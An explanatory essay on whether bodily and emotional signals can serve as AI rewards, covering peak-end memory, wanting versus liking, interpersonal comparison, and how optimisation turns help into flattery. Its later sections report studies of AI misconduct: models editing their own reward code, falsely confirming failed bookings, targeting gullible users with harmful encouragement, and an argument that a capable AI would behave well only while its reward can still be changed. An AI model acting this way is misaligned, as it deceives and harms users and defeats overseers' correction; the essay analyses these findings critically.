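In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would continuously record a person's pleasure, so that the area under the curve gave the total. If u(t) is how pleasant the experience is at time t, the total over an episode of length T is

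$$U = \int_0^T u(t)\,dt$$

Kahneman and his co-authors derive this rule from a few conditions, one of which is that adding a neutral period leaves the total unchanged. The rule implies that order doesn't matter, so a year with a miserable spring and a happy autumn is as good as the reverse. Some philosophers think a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if the totals are equal. Even a perfect sensor couldn't settle this disagreement, because it would record the same amounts of pleasure in both lives.

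Memory follows a different rule. In a Toronto hospital, patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and later rated the whole procedure. The later rating correlated at 0.67 with the average of the worst moment and the final moments, a pattern Kahneman and colleagues call the peak-end rule. The rating correlated at only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, even though length varied widely around an average of 23 minutes, and they call this duration neglect.

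Another experiment showed that these habits of memory can lead people to choose more pain. Thirty-two participants held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 69% chose the longer one. Most had felt a clear improvement at the end, with average pain falling from 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale of 0 to 14. If 8.5 was also their peak, the average of peak and final pain was 8.5 for the short trial and 6.45 for the long one, even though the long one added half a minute of pain to the same first 60 seconds.

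Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tried to put the effect to medical use. They randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients who had the extended procedure felt less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and remembered less discomfort overall (4.4 against 4.9). Over about five years, 53% of them and 48% of the others returned for another colonoscopy. That difference could easily have arisen by chance, and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for medical history, reason for the examination and findings, which gave the extended group 41% higher odds of returning.

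The trial is weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that people will accept extra pain for a better memory. The extended procedures lasted only about a minute longer on average, and total pain, estimated as average pain times average length, was roughly 97 pain-minutes with the extension and 99 without it. Average pain also predicted remembered discomfort better than either the peak or the ending did alone, but duration again had little effect.

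A wristband that perfectly recorded valence, or how good or bad a person feels, would measure experienced utility, which is how the day felt as it happened. A satisfaction question at the end of the day measures remembered utility, which is how the person judges it afterward. An assistant rewarded for the answers would learn to end conversations pleasantly, and would lose little reward by making an unpleasant conversation longer. Silver and Sutton's plan to correct a sensor-based reward with users' reports of satisfaction could introduce the same bias.

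Memories also have effects of their own. Patients who ranked their colonoscopy as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences returned less often than those who ranked it as the least bad (45% against 64%), and skipping a later examination can mean missing a cancer. A total of experienced utility would also have to include the pleasure or dread of remembering. Kahneman and colleagues offer their method for situations where someone has already decided, on other grounds, that experienced utility is a relevant standard, and they don't claim that pleasure is all that matters.

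### Wanting something and liking it

A person can want something without enjoying it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that they once held the standard view that dopamine produces pleasure. They changed their minds after experiments on how animals react to tastes. Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine no longer seek food, but they still lick their lips at sugar. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* reports that blocking dopamine in people reduced how much they said they wanted more of a food or drug, but not how much they said they liked it.

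Addiction is the best-known case of wanting something without enjoying it. According to *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, an addict's wanting can remain extremely strong long after the drug has stopped giving pleasure, and even when the addict knows that it does harm. Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks because he means a pull towards something. According to *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*, this pull may be unconscious and even unpleasant. Desire theorists usually mean something more like an aim, such as wanting to finish a degree, so a measurement of craving doesn't measure welfare on their theory either.

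A developer who buys a "reward signal" from a neurotechnology company needs to know which of these quantities the signal tracks. The table lists what some common signals most plausibly track.

| Signal | What it probably tracks |
|---|---|
| Activity of the smile muscles while eating | Liking, if the person isn't posing |
| Dopamine-related brain activity before a treat arrives | Wanting |
| Brain activity related to value while choosing | Decision utility |
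| Skin conductance | Arousal, which both craving and delight can raise |
| Reopening an app late at night | Wanting, or habit |
| A rating given during an experience | Experienced utility |
| A rating given the next day | Remembered utility |

Wanting may be easier to detect than liking. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes Berridge and Robinson's description of wanting as produced by large, robust brain systems and liking by smaller, fragile ones. If so, a decoder trained to find any brain activity associated with reward could mostly learn to detect wanting, and an assistant trained on the decoder's output would learn to make people want to keep using it.

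### Six hard cases

A woman at her brother's funeral is in great distress. If she looks at her phone, an assistant rewarded for raising her valence would try to take her mind off it. Most people would think that this served her badly, because she wants to be there and to grieve. An objective-list theorist could add that grief is part of having loved someone. A hedonist can reply that people who avoid mourning often suffer for it later, so the funeral is worth its pain. But this may not be true of every mourner. If the woman would have felt better for the rest of her life after staying home and watching a comedy, the hedonist has to say that she should have done that.

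Strenuous training is easier for hedonists to explain, since an hour of painful exercise can lead to months of better health and mood. A company that accepts hedonism only has to reward its assistant for its effects on how people feel over months. But some people train for a race even though they expect no net gain in pleasure. A desire theorist can say that finishing is good for them because they want it, while a hedonist has to call the training a mistake, at least as far as their own welfare goes.

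It isn't clear what a perfect sensor should read from someone watching a horror film. Her heart pounds and she covers her eyes, yet she paid for the ticket and would be annoyed if the film stopped. If pleasure is a particular kind of sensation, her fear may count as unpleasant. But philosophers have struggled to find any sensation common to eating hamburgers, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo, and some define a pleasure as an experience the person wants to continue. By that definition, she is enjoying herself. That definition also brings hedonism close to a desire theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Anyone training a decoder to measure valence first has to decide which definition the training labels will follow.

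Craving is a bigger problem for desire theories of welfare than for hedonism. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose every morning, and severe suffering if the person doesn't take it. If welfare depended only on the number and strength of satisfied desires, starting on the drug would improve a person's life. Desire theorists usually answer by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, including the desire not to become an addict. Hedonists don't have to revise their theory, because the drug adds no pleasure. However, a sensor that measured wanting would register a strong response every morning.

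Contentment in a deprived life is a harder case for hedonists. Suppose a woman was kept out of school, doesn't expect to choose her work or her husband, and has learned to be satisfied. Her readings are good, and telling her what other women are able to do might make them worse, so an assistant trained on her valence would have an incentive not to tell her. Hedonists can reply that oppression usually brings illness, fear and overwork, which are unpleasant even to someone resigned to them, and that she might be happier still with more freedom. That may well be true, but the sensor can't measure how she would have felt in a different life.

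Desire theories have a similar difficulty. The encyclopedia describes an orphan raised in a monastery who could become a cook or a gardener but chooses to remain a monk because he can't imagine the alternatives. Some desire theorists therefore count only what he would want if he were fully informed. An objective-list theorist can say that freedom and education are good for him, at the risk of telling contented people they are wrong about their own lives. Many disabled people object, with good reason, when others dismiss their satisfaction as mere adaptation.

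Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give a person whatever experiences she valued most for the rest of her life, such as writing a great novel, without her knowing she was connected to it. Her valence readings would be excellent. Nozick thought plugging in would be a serious mistake, because people want to actually do things and be a certain kind of person. Desire theorists can agree, since she wanted to write a novel and hasn't written one.

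According to the encyclopedia, the best reply for hedonists is to accept that the machine seems repellent and explain why. People who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it than people who become absorbed in reading or games for their own sake. Believing that these activities have value beyond pleasure therefore helps people get more pleasure, and the belief persists when they imagine the machine, where it would no longer help. This explains how the reaction could arise even if hedonism were true, but it isn't evidence that hedonism is true. The thought experiment would become a practical problem if an AI learned to stimulate pleasure directly.

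In ordinary life the theories seldom recommend different things, because people mostly want what they enjoy, and they enjoy friendship, health and success. Valence is therefore good evidence of welfare whichever theory is right, and severe pain is bad on almost any of them. Valence can become less reliable evidence when an AI is trained to raise it, because training rewards any behaviour that does so, including behaviour that leads to unusual situations in which people feel pleasure without getting the other goods.

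### Whose feeling is stronger

A company with more than one user also has to compare them. Suppose that the assistant can recommend one of two bus timetables. One would distress Ana, whose distress readings range from 0 to 20, and the other would distress Ben, whose readings range from 0 to 10. Ana's reading would rise by 4 and Ben's by 3. Ana might feel things more intensely than Ben does, or she might feel the same and have a body that produces larger readings. Without its baseline and noise terms, the calibration formula reduces to

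$$s_i = b_i f_i$$

where f_i is the strength of the feeling and b_i the strength of the response. If one person's reading is twice another's, the feeling could be twice as strong, or the response could be. Doubling b and halving f leaves every reading unchanged, so neither more readings nor calibration against self-reports can settle which it is.

Engineers often deal with different ranges by rescaling everyone to run from 0 to 1:

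$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

This looks like a technical adjustment, but it determines whose distress counts for more:

| | Ana | Ben | Timetable that does less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the raw reading | 4 | 3 | The one that distresses Ben |
| Rise after rescaling | 4/20 = 0.20 | 3/10 = 0.30 | The one that distresses Ana |
| Rise in feeling, if Ana can feel twice as much as Ben | 4 | 3 | The one that distresses Ben |
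| Rise in feeling, if they can feel equally much | 0.20 | 0.30 | The one that distresses Ana |

Rescaling gives the right answer only if Ana and Ben have the same capacity for feeling, and raw readings do so only if their bodies respond equally strongly. Their readings can't show which assumption is true. Dividing by each person's standard deviation, another common method, assumes that everyone's feelings vary by the same amount.

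The company also can't observe anyone's full capacity, only their highest and lowest readings so far. If Ben's readings stayed between 4 and 6 during a quiet month, an irritating email that takes him to 6 would get a rescaled score of 1, the worst possible distress. A woman who passed a kidney stone that month would also get a 1 for that, and her later toothache would score very low, so the procedure favours people with comfortable lives.

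Kahneman and colleagues are more optimistic about comparing feelings between people. They note that reported pain varies with a stimulus, such as an electric shock, in a similar way in different people. For 53 colonoscopy patients, an observer estimated the discomfort every minute, and the peak-end average of these estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' later ratings. The researchers also argue that people share a recognisable neutral point, "neither pleasant nor unpleasant", much as lukewarm water feels neither hot nor cold.

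These findings make it less likely that people's feelings differ greatly, but they don't establish a common unit. The observer judged from groans and grimaces, and someone who feels half as much pain could groan and rate their pain just like everyone else. The theory in the same paper fixes total utility only up to multiplication by a positive number, which is the same freedom b_i has here.

A shared neutral point would still let the company count how many users were above it, without comparing intensities. But that count would favour an assistant that mildly amused 51 people and tormented 49.

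It is sensible to assume by default that people have an equal capacity for feeling, since human nervous systems are much alike and nurses compare strangers' pain every day. Another argument for rescaling is that everyone deserves an equal say, whatever their capacity for feeling, but the pooled signal would then be more like a vote than a measurement of total welfare. Without rescaling, a company that maximised the total could serve what philosophers call a utility monster, someone whose feelings are so strong that they outweigh everyone else's.

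### Rewarding feelings that last

Some researchers accept that momentary pleasure is a poor target and try to reward a better pattern of feeling. *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds persistence, meaning how long a feeling lasts, to valence and arousal. Its ideal agent guides a user towards positive valence, moderate arousal and high persistence. In the paper's examples, gambling gives intense pleasure but crowds out relationships and careers, while a research setback feels bad but can lead to better work. If a user is upset and highly aroused, the reward temporarily gives more weight to relieving the distress.

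They propose to record the events, goals and feelings of people's daily lives and build a causal model of each person. An agent would then practise on simulated people before interacting with real ones. They haven't trained such an agent, and they leave open whether lasting positive feelings serve well-being best.

The proposal handles strenuous training well and the other hard cases less well. A contented person with few freedoms already has a calm, positive and lasting feeling, and someone in an experience machine could feel that way for life. The mourner's distress would prompt the agent to soothe her, unless its model of her included why she needed to grieve. The framework also mixes the three theories of welfare. Yin and colleagues define alignment with well-being in terms of people's preferences, reward the agent according to people's feelings, and give self-actualisation a high priority.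 When these conflict, as they do for someone who prefers gambling to self-actualisation, the outcome depends on the weights in the reward, which the paper doesn't specify.

Hormesis is a pattern in which a small dose helps and a large dose harms, as with coffee. *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry et al., 2025) proposes "hormetic alignment", which applies this pattern to anything an AI does repeatedly. The proposal starts from the psychological theory that a pleasure sets off a weaker but longer-lasting reaction in the opposite direction. If the next pleasure comes before the reaction has faded, the reactions accumulate and lower the person's mood.

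A simplified version shows how this produces a limit. Suppose a funny video gives 1 unit of pleasure, less 0.2 for each video already watched that evening:

| Videos watched | Pleasure from the last one | Total for the evening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 8 | −0.4 | 2.4 |
| 11 | −1.0 | 0 |

The evening is best with five or six videos, and after eleven videos the viewer is no better off than if they had watched none. An assistant rewarded for the immediate response would at least stop after the sixth. But if it received its reward before the reaction set in, every video would seem to be worth 1 unit and it would never stop. Spacing the videos out raises the number worth watching, because the reactions have time to fade.

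Henry's team simulated an AI that makes paperclips for an office, a small version of the thought experiment in which a machine turns the whole world into paperclips. With one set of parameters, the best batch was 5 paperclips and the limit was about 12. With another, the best steady rate was 0.015 a minute, or about one an hour, and the limit was 0.025. The team chose the parameters by hand so that the best values would be 5 and 0.015, so the simulation shows that the model can represent a sensible limit but not that it can discover one. No people took part, and the team acknowledges that a behaviour's value is more than the pleasure it gives.

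Using the method on real pleasures would require measuring how quickly each person's enjoyment turns to displeasure. Henry and his co-authors suggest brain scans and repeated questionnaires. Wrist sensors would be more convenient, but the watch in the Leiden study barely distinguished calm students from very stressed ones, so it could hardly detect the slight dip after a sixth video. Even with good measurements, a limit on repetition addresses only one way in which pleasure and welfare differ. It could stop an assistant from showing too many videos, but it wouldn't give the assistant a reason to tell the user that her business plan won't work.

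## How an AI could raise the signal without helping the person

An assistant rewarded for calm readings can earn that reward more easily by praising a user's business plan than by telling her it won't work. The praise lowers her measured stress, but the business still fails. This is signal manipulation, which means raising the measured signal without raising the welfare it is meant to track. The term doesn't imply that the AI intends to deceive anyone, since training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high reward.

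Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once a central bank relies on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Similarly, calm readings may go along with good advice until an AI is rewarded for producing them.

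### How harder training turns help into flattery

Suppose that the signal is a simple sum,

$$\text{signal} = \text{welfare} + \text{distortion}$$

and that the assistant has three possible replies to the business plan:

| Reply | Welfare | Distortion | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague remarks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound advice | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Flattery | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A system that always picked the highest signal would flatter. Real training usually moves a model only part of the way from its old behaviour, so the amount of flattery depends on how hard the training pushes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study this for sycophancy, a language model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when the user is wrong. They start from the idealised result of RLHF:

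$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here π₀ is the model before training, r is the reward for answer y to message x, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number λ is the optimisation pressure. It grows as developers relax the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. If the assistant begins with 60% vague remarks, 39% sound advice and 1% flattery, the formula gives these results:

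| Pressure λ | Sound advice | Flattery | Average signal | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 1% | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 78% | 5% | 1.73 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 82% | 16% | 2.11 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 66% | 34% | 2.33 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 21% | 79% | 2.79 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 1% | 99% | 2.99 | 0.03 |

Mild training helps the user because it mostly replaces vague remarks with sound advice, but stronger training replaces that advice with flattery. The signal keeps rising down the table, so a company that saw only the signal would have no reason to stop at 2.

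Shapira and colleagues prove that, for weak pressure, the change in how often a model shows some behaviour is roughly

$$\lambda\, p(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

where p is how often the model showed the behaviour before training, and the two averages are the rewards for answers with and without it. Flattery spreads if it earns more than the alternatives on average. The factor p(1 − p) is zero for something the model never does, so this kind of training can't amplify a trick that the model never tries.

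Weak and strong training can also have opposite effects. Suppose that honest answers always score 2, while flattering answers score 1 nineteen times out of twenty and 6 the other time. Flattery averages only 1.25, so gentle training makes it rarer. At λ = 1, the occasional 6 outweighs the many 1s, and the odds of flattery roughly triple from their level before training. A company could run a cautious pilot, find less flattery, then train harder and end up with more than it started with. Bodily signals may be prone to this if most compliments leave a user's pulse unchanged but a few produce a large response.

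A company can run into the same problem without any training. It could have the assistant write many replies to each message, predict the user's reading for each, and send the one with the best predicted reading. If 1% of replies are flattering, the chance that a batch contains at least one is 15% for 16 replies and 63% for 100.

### Four routes to a higher signal

An AI can raise a bodily signal at several points between the event and the reward, and the remedy depends on which point.

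| Route | Example | Does the user feel better? | Would a better decoder help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling the decoder | Moving difficult topics to the hours when stress scores run low | No | Yes |
| Altering the sensor or the data | Reminding her to charge the wristband just before bad news | No | No |
| Inducing the bodily state directly | Recommending a sedative | Probably | No |
| Changing the person | Encouraging her to drop every ambition that worries her | Yes | No |

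Neupane and colleagues trained a music generator whose scores from the reward model rose without a reliable change in listeners' brain waves. This came close to fooling a decoder. The generator had no plan to deceive the reward model, and an AI doesn't need one to raise its score this way.

An assistant that manages a user's phone might have enough access to the equipment to alter the data. It could lower the sampling rate during tense conversations or mark unfavorable readings as faulty. The closest experiment is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, beginning with political flattery. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that computed its own reward. It did so, without having been trained to, in only 45 of 32,768 trials, but versions of the model that had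 not gone through the series never did.

A drug, or a future device like Nozick's experience machine, could make a person actually feel better, so the reading would be accurate. Whether this is manipulation depends on one's theory of welfare. A hedonist would object to a sedative if it caused accidents or dependence, but not to pleasure merely because it came from a pill. Most other people would object that the user with the failing business would feel better but still have the same problem.

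Raising the signal by changing the person is the hardest method to distinguish from help, because a good therapist also changes people so that they feel calm more easily. An assistant might teach a user to stop dreading her tax return, which is probably good for her, or it might persuade her to stop seeing the one friend who criticises her spending. Either change would lower her stress for months, and even a perfect sensor would record the same improvement.

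### The dispute over smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, proposed in 2001 that intelligent machines should learn from signs of human happiness. He wanted to give machines emotions that would guide their learning, instead of laws that constrain their behaviour. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. The machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and treat the predictions as rewards.

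Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety non-profit, used the proposal as an example of failure in a book chapter he circulated in 2006. He asked whether a superintelligent machine with such code would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. The recogniser might count each picture as a happy human, and the pictures would be much easier to make.

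Hibbard (2006) answered on a mailing list that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than a person, which a molecular smiley face would not fool. In his public *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI smart enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a face.

Hibbard also complained that the criticism was out of date. In 2004 he had replaced the hard-wired recogniser with two parallel learning processes. One would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by the agreement of the humans it currently recognised. The other would learn how to behave, rewarded by happiness as the first process defined it. Hibbard thought this was safer than a fixed definition because recognition could keep up as the world changed.

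Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard (2006) distinguishes telling two things apart from classifying them as someone intended. Any computer can tell an image of a smiley from an image of a smiling person, because the pixels differ. But whether it groups the smiley with the examples of happiness depends on the rule it has learned, and many different rules fit the same training examples.

A small count makes the point for a wristband. Suppose that a decoder receives three yes-or-no facts: whether the user's pulse is slow, whether her skin is dry and whether she is sedated. There are eight possible combinations. If no volunteer in the laboratory was sedated, the training data covers at most four of them. The remaining four can each count as "content" or "not content", so 16 different rules agree perfectly with the data. One of them treats a drugged user as the most contented person the decoder has ever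 seen. Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* (2008) makes the same calculation for small black-and-white photographs of 65,536 pixels, for which the number of possible rules is

$$2^{2^{65{,}536}}$$

Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story about an army neural network trained to tell photographs with camouflaged tanks from photographs without them. It failed in the field because the tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days, and it had learned to detect clouds. He says he never found the story's source and that it may not be true.

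Yudkowsky thought continual correction wouldn't solve the problem, because the corrections would come at the wrong time. He argued in an earlier message that a young AI can't make molecular smileys, so nobody teaches it that they don't count. Once it can make them, the smileys heavily outnumber people's frowns. He thought the 2004 design had the same weakness at an earlier step, since the machine could build tiny loudspeakers that chirped agreement with its definition of happiness.

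*Magical Categories* raises another objection, which applies even if everything Hibbard said about recognition is true. A system could classify every human facial expression exactly as Hibbard would. While it is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, but once it is powerful enough, it can wire their faces into permanent smiles.

Hibbard asked for a fairer test case. His AI would recognise emotions as accurately as people do and keep relearning how to do so. It would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it gained nothing by killing miserable people, and average happiness, so that it gained nothing by changing the size of the population. It would also model what makes each person happy in the long term. Yudkowsky replied that these refinements didn't address his criticism. They do address part of it, since an AI that optimised for long-term happiness would gain little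 from a smile wired onto an unhappy face. But the AI would still judge long-term happiness by a learned rule, which could be wrong in situations its training didn't cover.

The disagreement reappeared in Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*. Hibbard argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, agreed that it could learn them but replied that it would not necessarily be motivated to act on them. By then Hibbard saw problems with rewards that come from an AI's environment and was working on alternatives. He also worried more about an AI that understood its wealthy owners' values perfectly and served only them.

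Modern machine learning lends some support to Hibbard on recognition. A current model that handles images and text can explain that a molecular drawing of a smile isn't a happy person, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and pictures. An astronomical number of rules still fit the data, but training doesn't pick among them at random, and large models often generalise much as people would. Yudkowsky's story suggests that a tank detector the size of a planet would have failed just like a small one, which is true if it is trained on only the same few photographs. But developers now add much more data along with the computing power.

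Yudkowsky's other points have lasted better. A decoder that works on ordinary inputs can still fail on inputs that an optimiser has selected for their high scores, as happened with the music. The gap between ability and motivation is now easy to see in chatbots, which can describe flattery accurately, advise against it and then flatter. Better sensors wouldn't prevent the forced smile, because it doesn't depend on a recognition error. Whether corrections would come too late depends on how quickly an AI gains the power to resist them, and we can't determine that from present-day experience.

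### Letting users correct the reward

Silver and Sutton's safeguard, in which reports of satisfaction correct a reward built from sensors, resembles Hibbard's 2004 design. A simplified version has a reward that is a weighted sum of k measured signals:

$$r_w = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_k s_k$$

At the lower level, the AI learns whatever behaviour makes this sum large. At the upper level, another procedure adjusts the weights so that the resulting behaviour satisfies the users. Silver and Sutton, who would use a neural network instead of a fixed sum, compare this correction to how people set goals for each other and revise them when somebody games the system. If an AI began to make too many paperclips, people would become concerned, and their concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources.

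For the wristband company, this procedure could work quite well against crude manipulation. Suppose the assistant learns that praising business plans keeps pulses low, and three months later several users report that its advice cost them their savings. The procedure then puts less weight on pulse and more on whether users' businesses are making money. A few hundred reports could correct a reward the assistant has used in millions of conversations.

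But this works only if users notice the harm and their satisfaction is harder to manipulate than their pulse. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that user feedback can be seen as the AI's overall objective, with the sensor-based reward as a means to it. Goodhart's law then applies to satisfaction. Users may stay satisfied if the assistant persuades them that their businesses failed because of bad luck, and then the weights won't change.

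Byrnes's 2025 reply goes further. He imagines a reward with a hundred adjustable weights on quantities such as a user's body mass index, a company's profits or the number of likes. He argues that every setting would be dangerous if a sufficiently capable AI maximised the resulting reward, so a clever way of choosing the weights wouldn't help. An AI rewarded for a user's heart rate, sleep and step count might use threats to make him exercise. Adding a term for his distress would give the AI a reason to control how he expressed it.

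He also doubts that the correction would keep working. Developers today find a fault, change the reward and train again. An AI that could plan well over long periods would foresee this. Changing its reward would interfere with what it currently pursues, so it would have reason to behave well while anyone could still make that change. Rewarding the AI only for short-term results would weaken this incentive but also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

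Byrnes doesn't think this describes today's chatbots, which get most of their behaviour from imitating human writing. In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, he predicts such failures will return as a serious problem in the next kind of AI, because developers write reinforcement learning's reward functions in code rather than natural language.

His claim that every setting of the weights is bad rests on examples, and he admits that he had to guess at parts of the design. Silver and Sutton's reward network takes the user's interactions with the AI as input, so it could in principle penalise threats that a user complained about, which a list of meters could not do. But that network would also be learned, and the AI could fool it. The objection about foresight seems stronger because it applies to any correction that a capable AI can anticipate. It would matter a great deal for an AI that ran a hospital,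 but it matters little for a wristband assistant that can only send messages and that its developers can replace overnight.

### What happened with thumbs-up ratings

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which an AI trained on bodily signals learned to manipulate people. The closest experiments use user ratings, which, like bodily signals, are quick responses to what the AI has just said.

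In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The conversations started from about 128,000 situations in which users asked for emotional support, help with a booking, advice about a risky action or views on politics.

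The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost all of these situations, but within a few rounds it learned harmful ways to earn approval. When its booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, or asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It left out the drawbacks of harmful actions that users were considering, such as taking up smoking, and encouraged drug use or violence in users who wanted support for it. The model sometimes used these tactics without being programmed to, and the ratings made them more common.

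In another version of the emotional-support conversations, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to pick them out and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This would barely show in an average. If flattery raised the signal by 3 points for 2% of the wristband company's users and didn't change it for the rest, the average would rise by 0.06 points.

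The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety training reduced the harm only a little, but it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. These results come from small 2024 models and artificial users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of those users behaved unrealistically. A model can also detect gullibility more easily from hints in a written description than in a real person.

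A milder case involved real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

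OpenAI's tests looked good before the release, but its standard evaluations didn't measure sycophancy. Some expert testers said the new model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it liked it. This is the company's own early account, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The account is therefore reasonable evidence that approval can hide a fault, but weaker evidence that the ratings caused it.

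Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on a range of models and datasets. They found that reward models often scored agreement with a false belief higher than correction, and that the gap predicted whether training would make a model more or less sycophantic. Reward models didn't favor agreement on every question, and where people preferred accuracy, training reduced sycophancy.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had participants discuss personal conflicts with chatbots. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. The signal went up even though, on most views of welfare, the participants' relationships were worse off. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at the University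 of Oxford trained five language models to sound warmer and found that they made more factual errors and agreed with more false beliefs, particularly when the user's message expressed sadness. An assistant trained to soothe distressed users would most need warmth in those conversations.

### From ratings to readings

The mathematics of amplification applies to any reward, whether it comes from a thumbs-up or a wristband reading. If manipulative answers earn more reward than honest ones, training will spread them. The false booking confirmation would also raise a reward based on calmness, because a traveller who believes she has a seat will be calmer than one who has just heard about an error, and she will stay calm until she gets to the airport.

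The kind of manipulation may be different, though. People who rate answers tend to like agreement, but their pulse may not respond to it. The stress scores in the Leiden study barely followed what students felt and varied much more with the time of day. An assistant trained on scores from such a watch would increase its reward more by choosing when to talk to people than by flattering them. Better decoders would make timing less effective but flattery more so, since a decoder that detected pleasure accurately would also detect the pleasure of being flattered.

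Users also have less control over bodily signals than over ratings. A user who recognises flattery can give it a thumbs-down even though she enjoyed it, but her wristband would still record the enjoyment. However, an involuntary signal might occasionally catch a manipulation that the user had accepted, if she felt uneasy about a decision she told the assistant she was happy with.

A wristband would also give the assistant more information about whom to manipulate. The model in the Williams experiment had to infer susceptibility from a written description. An assistant that read the signal during a conversation could try a compliment, see how strongly the user responded, and remember the result.

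### Remedies

Combining several signals makes manipulation harder if the signals fail for different reasons. Suppose flattery scores 3 on pulse and 0 on whether the business is profitable a year later, while sound advice scores 2 on both. Sound advice wins, with an average of 2 against 1.5. Pairing pulse with skin conductance would help much less, because a sedative or a soothing lie can calm the heart and the sweat glands together. An extra signal can also make things worse, as OpenAI found. If the main reward gives sound advice 2 and flattery 1, and a new signal gives them 2 and 4, flattery wins if the new signal has more than a third of the weight. Using the lowest score instead would give flattery 1 and sound advice 2, but it lets the least accurate sensor block good behaviour.

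Later measurements detect manipulation that wears off or has consequences. The traveller's reading at the airport would count against the false confirmation. OpenAI's first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But many things besides the assistant affect a user over a year, so the company would need far more data to detect the assistant's influence, and would have to wait a year for it. Delayed measurement also rewards the assistant more for changing people, because a lasting change in a user's standards raises every later reading.

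One answer to that problem is to judge a change by the values the person had before the AI influenced her. At the start, the company could ask the user whether she would want an assistant to make her less ambitious if it also made her calmer. If she said no, her later contentment with a less ambitious life wouldn't count in the assistant's favour. But people also change for the better. A man who once despised therapy may be glad that someone talked him into it, even though his earlier values would have ruled it out. Requiring approval from both the earlier and the later person would prevent most manipulation, but it would also prevent changes like his.

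In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining a good outcome for people whose preferences an AI can influence. They found that each one either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful. A company could still judge outcomes by a user's earlier values in clearer cases, such as when she has said that she wants to keep her friends and hear criticism of her work.

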